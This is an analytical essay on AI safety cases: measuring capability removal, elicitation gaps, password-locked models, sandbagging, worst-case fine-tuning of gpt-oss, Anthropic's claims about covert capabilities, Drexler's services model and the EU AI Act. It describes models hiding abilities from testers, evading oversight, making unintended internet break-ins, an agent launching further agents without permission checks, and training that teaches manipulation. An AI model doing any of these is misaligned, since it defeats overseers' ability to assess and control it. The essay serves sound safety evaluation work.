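If a training-data filter catches everything about a fact, the model's weights contain no trace of it, which is removal in the strictest sense. A capable model may still learn the fact in minutes from a suitable text. A safety case that establishes only complete removal therefore leaves out what an attacker cares about, which is how easily the fact can be restored. It is more useful to describe removal by how much effort restoration would take.

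An attacker will take the cheapest route to the capability:

*price = min(restore by fine-tuning, supply in the prompt, get it elsewhere).*

Suppose that restoring a skill by fine-tuning costs $13,500, but putting a $200 manual in the prompt works nearly as well. The attacker then needs only $200, and a better filter won't change that. If a free open-weight model already has the skill, the cost is close to zero. If a fact is in no public document or other model, the cost might be $13,500 or more, and whether that is enough to stop an attacker depends on what they can pay. An attacker who buys expert text on weapons may also need the model less, since the experts who wrote it could answer the same questions.

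A developer should therefore report the cost of restoring the skill by fine-tuning, whether the necessary text is public, and how the model performs with that text in the prompt. The cost estimate should also account for sharing, because if the weights are public, one person can pay to restore the skill and upload the result for others to download.

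## How testers try to show that a capability is absent

An estimate of the effort needed to restore a skill is only as good as the attack used to produce it, because a better attack might need less. Every claim that a model lacks a capability has the same weakness. If a model writes a working exploit for a program it has never seen, a tester can confirm this by running the exploit, and then only has to measure how often the model succeeds. If the model fails to write one, the tester has to explain why. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, or the tester may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

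A claim that a model lacks a capability, unlike a claim that it has one, must hold under every set of conditions. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company did not have to find such capabilities first. An inconclusive test is enough to delay a release when the developer must show that a capability is absent, but not when a delay requires evidence of danger.

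### From a harmful strategy to a test score

Testers begin by listing the ways somebody could use an unrestricted model to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues advise them to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Later steps can't make up for an omission from this list. If nobody lists fraudulent emails as a way into a company's network, no test will measure how well the model writes them, and even perfect results will be no evidence about that route. A capable model might devise a strategy that no human tester thought of, so Clymer and colleagues also suggest testing its ability to plan.

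The testers then choose proxy tasks. Failure on these tasks is evidence of inability only if the attack requires the skill they measure. For example, a model that fails to find a flaw in a program by reading its source code might still help a criminal get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Goemans and colleagues call the use of proxy tasks a substitution, because it replaces a claim about attacks with a claim about a set of tasks. They require a separate claim that the tasks are representative, supported by expert opinion or by experiments with people. Tasks that are harder than the real attack are dangerous because a model may fail them and still be able to do harm, while tasks that are too easy only cause false alarms.

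Testers next try to elicit the capability. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best method for inability arguments. People who can do the task record how they do it, and the testers train the model on these demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A failure here is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because training can strengthen only what the model happens to do. If one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a success for training to strengthen.

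Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill the model has. The model may be able to do the task only by a different method from the one in the demonstrations, the examples may be too few or too similar, or the training may go badly. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist the training to hide what it can do. They say nobody yet understands well when fine-tuning reliably brings out a skill.

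The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance testers get from a model and the best anyone could get. If the gap is large, even an accurate test score is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

Testers allow for the remaining gap with a margin of safety, which they estimate by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task or single components of it. One model might be able to explain a known software flaw but not exploit it, even in a practice program. Another might exploit a simplified target and fail only against a fully patched system. Both would score zero on the hardest task, but a slightly better prompt could make the second model dangerous. Without the easier tasks, a developer couldn't tell the two models apart. The margin also has to cover changes after release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning from its users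 and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, works out steps towards a weapon that it didn't know before.

How much a failed test is worth depends on the probability *q* that a capable model would have failed it too. If *π* is the probability before the test that the model is capable, and an incapable model always fails, then

*P(capable, given failure) = πq / (πq + 1 − π).*

Suppose testers start with a 30% probability that a model has a capability, and the model then scores zero on their test. If a capable model would have failed only one time in ten, the probability falls to about 4%. If poor elicitation means that a capable model would have failed seven times in ten, the probability falls only to about 23%.

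### Three hundred failures

Suppose testers run a model 300 times on tasks that require a working exploit, and it fails every time. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.*

If about 300 attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

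The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model always gets the same result on the same task, the testers have only 30 independent results. The bound is then about 9.5%.

Even a perfect set of 300 independent runs bounds the success rate only for the conditions under which the testers ran the model. Write *B₀* for those conditions: the weights as they were, the prompt, the tools and the way of picking tokens. The testers have shown, with 95% confidence, that

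*p(B₀) < 1%,*

but an inability argument needs a limit on the best an attacker could achieve:

*the largest p(B), over all conditions B within the attacker's means, < 1%.*

Testers cannot show that a capability is absent through runs under *B₀*, however many they do. A model that refused all 300 requests might succeed 40% of the time after fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations.

Testing under more conditions helps, but only for the conditions tested. If the testers got 300 failures under each of 20 different set-ups and wanted to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, each bound would rise to about 2%, and none would cover an attacker who used a different set-up. More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but to reduce the elicitation gap, the testers have to find better ways of getting the model to perform.

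### Models that hide a known ability

Testers usually can't measure an elicitation gap, because they would already have to know the model's best performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by fine-tuning language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

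Because the experimenters have the password, they can score any method of elicitation. One natural measure is the share of the hidden performance that the method recovers:

*share recovered = (e − w) / (s − w),*

where *w* is the model's score without the password, *s* its score with the password and *e* its score after elicitation. If a model solves 5% of a set of programming problems without the password and 45% with it (both figures are invented), a method that raises the first score to 41% has recovered 90% of what was hidden.

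Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden abilities. It also brought back abilities that the demonstrations did not cover, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked behind a different password. Training on one task thus seems to undo a general tendency to perform badly, much as retraining on some erased facts brought back others after unlearning. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning still often worked, but they consider elicitation less reliable then.

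This limit matters most for the strongest models. Testers can get good demonstrations of exploit writing from security experts for a model to imitate, but they have no such source for a skill that no human has. If a model could find flaws that every expert misses, its testers would have to rely on rewarding its successes, and a model that was hiding the skill might produce no successes to reward.

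*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of concealment that is harder to undo. The researchers built ordinary password-locked models and models that hid their abilities by circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering the models' activations did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability that circuit breaking had hidden, so a tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the model could not program.

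These experiments give stronger evidence against the methods that failed than for the methods that succeeded. The researchers had hidden the abilities by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to recover by fine-tuning. The models also had no aims of their own and did not resist. A method that failed in these tests probably won't work on subtler concealment, but one that succeeded may still fail on a model that became evasive during its original training. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

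Developers often let outside testers only send prompts to a model. Testers can find dangerous capabilities this way, but they are in a poor position to confirm that a capability is absent. To support an inability argument, they would need permission to train the model, or the developer would have to train it for them and let them check how it was done.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

A password-locked model is an artificial case of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could cause sandbagging by training a model to do badly on a regulator's questions. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected an emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes during the test. An AI system might also sandbag without anyone intending it to, if it had learned to pursue some goal and could work out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict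 it.

Balesni and colleagues describe how a system whose ability to attack computers poses a very high risk could underperform in tests, leading its developer to rate it as a medium risk. Every later decision that relies on the rating, such as how well to guard the weights, would then be based on an underestimate of the risk.

The statistical bound assumes that the model performs in tests as it does in real use, and sandbagging breaks that assumption. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten and always fails those. In the other tests and in real use, it writes a working exploit 2% of the time. Its success rate in tests is then 0.2%, so 300 test runs have about a 55% chance of containing no successes. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the skill. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't easily check whether the model still distinguishes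 the tests from real use.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. It changes the weights towards good answers, whatever caused the bad ones, but it could still fail against a system that resists training. Balesni and colleagues therefore describe another argument, that a system can't scheme because it doesn't understand its own situation well enough or can't do the necessary reasoning. They wrote in 2024 that the leading systems were on the verge of being able to reason this way, though only in forms that people could easily oversee.

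### OpenAI trains its own model for harm

The clearest use of worst-case testing in a real decision came in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, the company simulated an attacker who had downloaded the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

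Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both subjects, OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss possibly added a little to what people could already do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

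OpenAI needed to know what gpt-oss could do after someone had removed its restrictions and trained it further, and the direct way to find out was to do both. Testing the model behind a filter would not have shown this, because people who downloaded it would run it without OpenAI's filter. Testing the ordinary version could also have been misleading, since a low score might have come from refusals rather than inability.

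The comparisons support two arguments. The first is that if gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, then neither is gpt-oss. This is close to an inability argument, but it depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If the tests of o3 missed something, the conclusion about gpt-oss could also be wrong, and OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models supports the argument that the release adds little. This argument doesn't depend on any absolute threshold, but developers can use it to justify a long series of small increases in capability. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the best model before it, every developer could truthfully report a marginal increase, and the tenth model would be 63% more capable than the best model available before the first release.

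OpenAI's training also gave only an estimate of the worst case. It very likely went further than a lone criminal could, because OpenAI has more expertise and hardware and knew the model better than anyone. It is a weaker guide to what a government could do, or to what ordinary users could do years later with better techniques, so a margin between gpt-oss and the danger level would have to cover both. The training is still much stronger evidence than a developer usually provides, because the testers tried to make the model dangerous and reported how far they got.

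### Anthropic's claim that its models can't hide much

Testers can't train a model for every kind of harm, and a model that resisted training could still deceive them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this problem with an inability claim about deception. Its first claim about misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend) is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The claim covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as they stood on 15 July.

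Anthropic defines a covert capability as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight methods the company uses to evaluate it and limit the damage it could do. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains why the report's most important claim is that the models largely lack this capability. Many of the other claims rely on Anthropic not having seen dangerous misbehaviour, which is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. In the formula for a failed test, *q* is then the probability that a seriously misaligned model would leave no trace. If the models are bad at hiding, *q* is small and a clean record is strong evidence against serious misalignment. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many other claims would fail if this one were false.

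The evidence comes from tests of separate skills that deception would require. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's models are poor at working through hard problems without writing down their reasoning, at keeping things out of that written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only on well-chosen occasions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview had covered similar skills in April: opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

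These are proxy tasks, and a model that was good at deception might recognise them as tests and do badly on purpose, as thezvi objects. This objection is weaker if the ability to deceive grows gradually, because some earlier models should then have made clumsy attempts that testers would probably have caught. But Anthropic lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their covert capabilities might be stronger than it thinks. Any of these would weaken the argument from gradual growth.

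Another objection is that the people monitoring a model may miss misbehaviour. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times by thezvi's count. The company noticed the three break-ins among them only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. The models were not hiding anything, so these cases are not evidence of covert capabilities. They do suggest that misbehaviour can go unnoticed without any skill at concealment, so *q* may be larger than tests of the models alone would indicate. The break-ins also occurred at a rate of about one in 47,000, so a test of 300 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

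In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only the company's internal version of the report.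 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Both sides reached the same rating, but their different reasons matter. If safeguards kept the risk low, it could stay low as models improved, provided that the safeguards improved too, but if the risk is low because models have limited capability, the margin shrinks with each new model. The report's argument about rare kinds of misalignment depends partly on limited capability. It breaks a catastrophic plot into the many things a model would have to get right, and concludes that current models aren't good enough to manage them all. A modest improvement on every step can use up a margin that looked comfortable. For example, if a plot has ten independent steps, a model that manages each with a probability of 80% would complete the plot about 11% of the time, while a model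 that manages each with a probability of 95% would complete it about 60% of the time.

Reviewers have few alternatives to judging a system by its capabilities. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well. A tester can check whether a model can write exploits by trying to train it to write them, but there is no equally direct test of what the model would do with that skill.

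Capability thresholds have their own problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had reworded in the same report. A safety margin has to be measured from a fixed threshold, and in this case the developer and its reviewer could not agree on whether the models had crossed it.

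## Whether a restricted general model is merely a service

A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous ability can still point to what the product does. The broadband assistant answers a question about a bill or a router, and then the conversation ends. It seems natural to call this merely a service and treat the model's other abilities as irrelevant. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the most detailed account of AI as a set of services.

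### Bounded tasks and broad knowledge

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of systems that perform tasks somebody wants done, rather than the single powerful agent, improving itself and pursuing its own goals, that earlier writing often imagined. In a talk on the same ideas, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that these systems do this "in bounded time with bounded resources". Translating a letter is a service in this sense, while making somebody as rich as possible is a goal with no natural stopping point. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of services, without any single system having to do everything, as long as one of them could develop new services on request.

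Translation is Drexler's main example. A translation system is a function from one piece of text to another,

*T: string → string,*

and each request is a separate episode. But a good translator needs to know a great deal about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, because texts refer to all of them. Drexler therefore denied that a system must be ignorant to be safe. Even superhuman knowledge of the world, he wrote, "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior".

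Drexler's argument uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant system could have terrible goals, but Drexler pointed out that its goal could equally well be small. Money, influence and extra computers help with almost any open-ended project, but they are no use to a system whose task ends once it has translated a letter.

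Drexler's report also predicts that when a developer optimises an AI system for one task, abilities far from that task will be "reliably absent". Engineering for one purpose rules out others, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. In AI, unneeded abilities take up computing power, so a developer who takes this into account will leave them out. Drexler expected services as different as translation, aircraft design and computer hacking to run on largely separate systems, and he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks.

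If that prediction had come true, calling a model "merely a service" would be a strong safety claim. A broadband assistant would be unable to write exploits, and anyone who stole its weights would get a program that could only help with routers.

### What the services model left out

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. By 2023, critics were objecting that the report had neglected foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Their objection was mainly about cost. Suppose that training a separate system for each task costs $1,000 billion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

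*separate systems: 1,000n; general model: 999 + n.*

For one task, a separate system and the general model cost the same. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10,000 billion and the general model costs $1,009 billion. The figures are hypothetical, but large developers now build services by adapting general models.

Drexler's efficiency argument then favours the opposite conclusion. The developer of a single-purpose system keeps an ability only if it is worth more to that one purpose than it costs. The developer of a shared model keeps an ability of cost *c* if

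*v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c,*

where each *v* is its value to one customer. Programming skill may be worth nothing to the broadband company, but it is worth a lot to software firms, so it stays in the model, and the ability to write exploits comes with it. Removing it from the broadband company's copy would cost extra and wouldn't improve a single answer about a bill.

A large general model is expensive to run for simple work, so a developer may compress it after adapting it to a task. Compression might remove some unneeded skills, but testers would need to check whether it removes a particular dangerous one.

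The critics disagreed about how much of Drexler's picture was still accurate. Some argued that GPT-4 already resembled a unified entity more than an economy of separate services, because all its copies shared weights and memories. They thought OpenAI sold it as a service for business reasons, so this was little evidence about its nature. Others replied that GPT-4 didn't plan or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals, and so was the sort of bounded service Drexler had described. The two sides were largely describing different things, since GPT-4 was a general model that most people used for bounded tasks.

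### Two assistants that look the same to customers

Suppose the broadband company can choose between two assistants. One is a small model trained only for broadband support, and the other is a general model behind a system prompt and a classifier. Both give good answers about bills and have the same access to the billing system.

| Event | Trained only for broadband support | Built on a general model |
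|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Answers about bills and routers | The same |
| Jailbreak | Bad answers or misuse of the billing tools | The same, and possibly a working exploit |
| Theft of the weights | A model with little use elsewhere | A general model without its classifier |
| Redeployment with new tools | Mostly failure outside broadband support | Whatever the model can do with those tools |
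| Fine-tuning on exploits | Training has to teach nearly the whole skill | Training may only have to undo refusals |

Records of ordinary use can't show which assistant the company has. By Bayes' rule,

*odds after seeing the records = odds before × P(records, given narrow) / P(records, given general).*

If both assistants would produce the same million conversations about bills, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the records don't change the odds. So a long history of harmless service supports claims about the product but adds almost no support for claims about the weights.

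The narrow assistant is an idealisation. Even a support assistant needs broad knowledge of language and everyday life to understand an angry customer who describes a fault badly. A translation system that can handle any text has to know a good deal of chemistry and engineering, so a thief who stole the model would have a good starting point for further training. That breadth of knowledge may be harmless while the system is translating, as Drexler argued, but still matter a great deal once somebody else has the weights.

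Knowing that a model is a function from string to string offers limited reassurance, because such a function can still turn a request into a working exploit. The form guarantees that the system does nothing directly except return text, but it doesn't limit what the text contains or what a person does with it.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler returned to his report in 2023 and admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services. Language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his abstract model fitted reality well, because general capabilities can support focused roles and generality makes specialisation easier.

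There are good reasons to see a restricted general model as merely a service. A company that wants a support assistant no longer has to teach a machine English. It can adapt a general model with a prompt, some examples or a little reinforcement learning, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable at its task than the unadapted model. Similarly, an accountant could have trained as a nurse, but this doesn't make accountancy an open-ended activity or give the accountant goals involving hospitals.

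Language models also supported Drexler's separation of knowledge from goals. In 2019 he had taken seriously the possibility that general intelligence would require agents that explore humanlike environments, and he had warned that such training brought special risks. Language models instead acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting in the world. A developer can also stop training a model before deploying it, so that it doesn't learn from the work it does. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of improving services and not as an inscrutable independent agent.

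The reply convincingly answers the question that most concerned Drexler, whether very capable AI has to be an agent with its own agenda. But it doesn't support the prediction that a system would lack abilities far from its task. If general capabilities support a focused role, the system in that role has those capabilities. A developer therefore can't use the 2023 version of the services model in an inability argument.

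Drexler also conceded that the lesson of language models was far from reassuring, because models that can imitate many kinds of people could readily attempt worst-case agentic behaviour, whether or not this was rational for them. The same model might carry out a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on its prompt. General agents now looked easier to him to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He had already warned in his 2019 report that services could help bad actors and that combinations of services might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it.

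### Specialists under a general model

His later essays describe a compromise between separate systems and one system that does everything. In Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), a general model acts as an orchestrator, which breaks a job into parts and hands them to specialised models. He admits there that he had had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become, but he expects cost to encourage specialisation again. Larger models need more computing power for each token and also more tokens, so the compute for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size:

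*compute ∝ N².*

The compute for one model with 500 billion weights could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion weights each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion.

In the proposal most relevant to safety, which appears in a note, Drexler suggests limiting what the orchestrator knows by filtering and rewriting its training data, and giving it selective access to outside resources. This combines capability removal with access rules. If it worked, someone who stole the orchestrator would get a model that is good at managing tasks but not the specialist models it directs, and someone who stole a cardiology model would get only its ability in cardiology.

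The benefit depends on how the developer makes the specialists. Drexler notes that fine-tuning can add a specialised skill to a model of any size, but adding a skill doesn't remove the model's other abilities. A hundred specialists adapted from one general model could give a thief a hundred chances to steal much the same model. Testing each component separately also isn't enough, because Drexler points out that an orchestrator with minimal capabilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. The assembled system might be able to attack a network even if no component could do so alone.

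Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, relies on organisation for safety. Competing models propose plans, other models criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority. Safety then doesn't require every component to be reliable. Drexler had summed up the idea in January 2025 in his essay series *AI Prospects*, writing that people "don't have to" trust entities smarter than themselves.

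This is a control argument as Clymer and colleagues define the term. It may be a good one, because several independent critics are harder to fool than one. But it works only while the organisation remains in place, and a stolen model would no longer have its critics and supervisors. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also acknowledges that deceptive models and human misuse remain risks, which Drexler regards as problems of engineering and governance rather than inevitable results of high capability.

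### Three claims in one phrase

A developer who calls a system merely a service may mean that the deployment is a service, that the system has no wider abilities, or that it has no wider aims. These claims are easy to confuse because all three seem true of an assistant used only to answer questions about routers.

Whether the deployment is a service depends on its configuration. An auditor can check whether each job has a limit on time and spending, which tools the model can call, what it remembers between conversations, and who can change these settings. The auditor also has to check that the limits work. One of Anthropic's internal agents had an assigned job, but nothing effectively limited how it did that job, and it started further agents without the usual permission checks. Logs and tests that try to exceed the limits are good evidence of whether they work, and auditors can collect both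 without understanding the model's weights.

Selling a restricted model as a service does not show that the model lacks wider abilities. Anthropic sells Fable 5 as a service with cyber classifiers, for example, but it has the same weights as Mythos 5. To show that an ability is absent, testers have to try to bring it out, including by fine-tuning if the claim is meant to hold after the weights are stolen. The developer also has to say whether "cannot" means that the interface blocks the ability or that the model lacks it.

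A restricted deployment doesn't show that a system has no wider aims. A model that would copy its own weights to an outside server if it could may answer every question perfectly while it has only a billing tool. Its record will then look the same as that of a model with no such tendency. The record is evidence about its aims only if the model had opportunities to do something else and the company would have noticed if it had taken them.

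The break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured security tests show that a developer can limit a model's task without limiting the means it will use to complete it. The models may have had no goal beyond their assigned task. Drexler's translation example doesn't illustrate this problem because a translator has hardly any choice of means.

Evidence about aims is the hardest to get. One possible test adapts Harding and Sharadin's way of telling what an output is directed at. The tester changes a detail that should matter only to a system with a wider aim, such as whether the company plans to replace the model next week, and checks whether the answers about bills change. A change would need explaining, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model has no wider aim, because it might have detected the test or have a wider aim that the detail doesn't affect. Testers would also need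 trials in which the model could gain access or resources that its task didn't require.

Drexler concedes that a prompt can lead a model to act like an agent with large ambitions. The claim that a model has "no wider aims" may therefore be true under the company's prompt but false under another. Like a claim about abilities, it should state the conditions under which it holds.

How much each of the two claims matters depends on the threat. If a criminal jailbreaks or steals a model, the criminal supplies the aim, so the model's lack of wide aims protects nobody. If the worry is that a model will deliberately cause harm without any human asking for it, both ability and aim matter, and a developer who can rule out either has a useful argument. Drexler is right that wide abilities don't imply wide aims, which helps with deliberate harm by the model but hardly at all with misuse.

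### Where calling it a service helps

The service description is still useful for accidents in ordinary use. Suppose a model makes a damaging mistake in one action out of 10,000, independently each time. A support conversation with 20 actions then has a 0.2% chance of containing such a mistake, while an open-ended project with 5,000 actions has a chance of about 39%. If the company runs 250 support conversations, they also total 5,000 actions, and it should expect the same number of mistakes overall. But each mistake happens in a conversation that soon ends, with access to one customer's bill, and staff can correct the system before the next one. In an open-ended project, the model may build on its mistake for thousands more actions.

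A defined task also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If the assistant's job is to explain bills and it cancels a customer's contract, it has clearly exceeded its task, and investigators can ask who gave it the power to cancel contracts. If its instruction were as vague as "improve the business", people could disagree about whether it had exceeded it. Drexler contrasts agents, whose plans may be internal and opaque, with organised groups of AI systems that write out their plans for inspection and have separate roles with limited time and budgets. Written plans help to determine whether the model's developer, the broadband company or the user caused the harm.

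Bounded tasks also affect incentives, although here the details matter. A developer paid to provide correct answers about routers has little reason to train a system that seeks power. But it may have reason to train one that manipulates customers. Drexler's report analyses this for systems that give advice. If training rewards the results that advice produces, it maximises

*P(accepted) × (value if accepted),*

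so it pays to make the advice persuasive. If training rewards only the value *given that* the client accepts, persuasion earns nothing.

Suppose an honest recommendation is worth £10 to a customer who follows it, and half of customers do. An exaggerated one is worth £8, but 90% of customers follow it. Training on results favours the exaggeration, because its average value per customer is £7.20 (0.9 × £8), compared with £5 (0.5 × £10) for the honest recommendation. The honest recommendation wins if training counts only the value to customers who follow it. Both systems provide the same bounded service and neither has goals beyond the conversation, but the one trained on results has learned to mislead. Drexler expected competition often to favour manipulative systems, and wrote in 2019 that this was already happening.

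### Purpose and model in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the service and the model behind it. Some duties depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For the broadband assistant these duties are light, and the main one is to ensure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

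If the company uses the same assistant to assess customers' creditworthiness, the Act classifies that use as high-risk. The provider then needs, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation and arrangements for human oversight, and it must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A company that changes the purpose of somebody else's system in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. These duties can arise without any change to the weights. This is a sensible way to handle redeployment, because whoever chooses a new use takes on the obligations that come with it.

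The Act places other duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A developer therefore can't escape these duties by selling a general model as a router assistant.

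Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

*operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.*

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold. Its developer has to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to protect against attack covers theft, which rules about the broadband company's intended purpose could hardly address.

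Training compute is only a rough proxy for dangerous ability. Erasing a model's skill at exploits doesn't reduce the compute already used to train it, so successful capability removal leaves the model above the threshold. A distilled model may fall below the threshold and still have learned the skill from a stronger model. The Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risks and letting developers argue that models above it don't. A developer who bases that argument on capability removal would need the kind of evidence that an inability argument requires.

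Neither set of duties depends directly on whether a system has wider aims, though the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. The US order that suspended Fable 5 also applied regardless of what users wanted the model for. It restricted access by nationality, whereas the European rules require the developer to test and protect the model.
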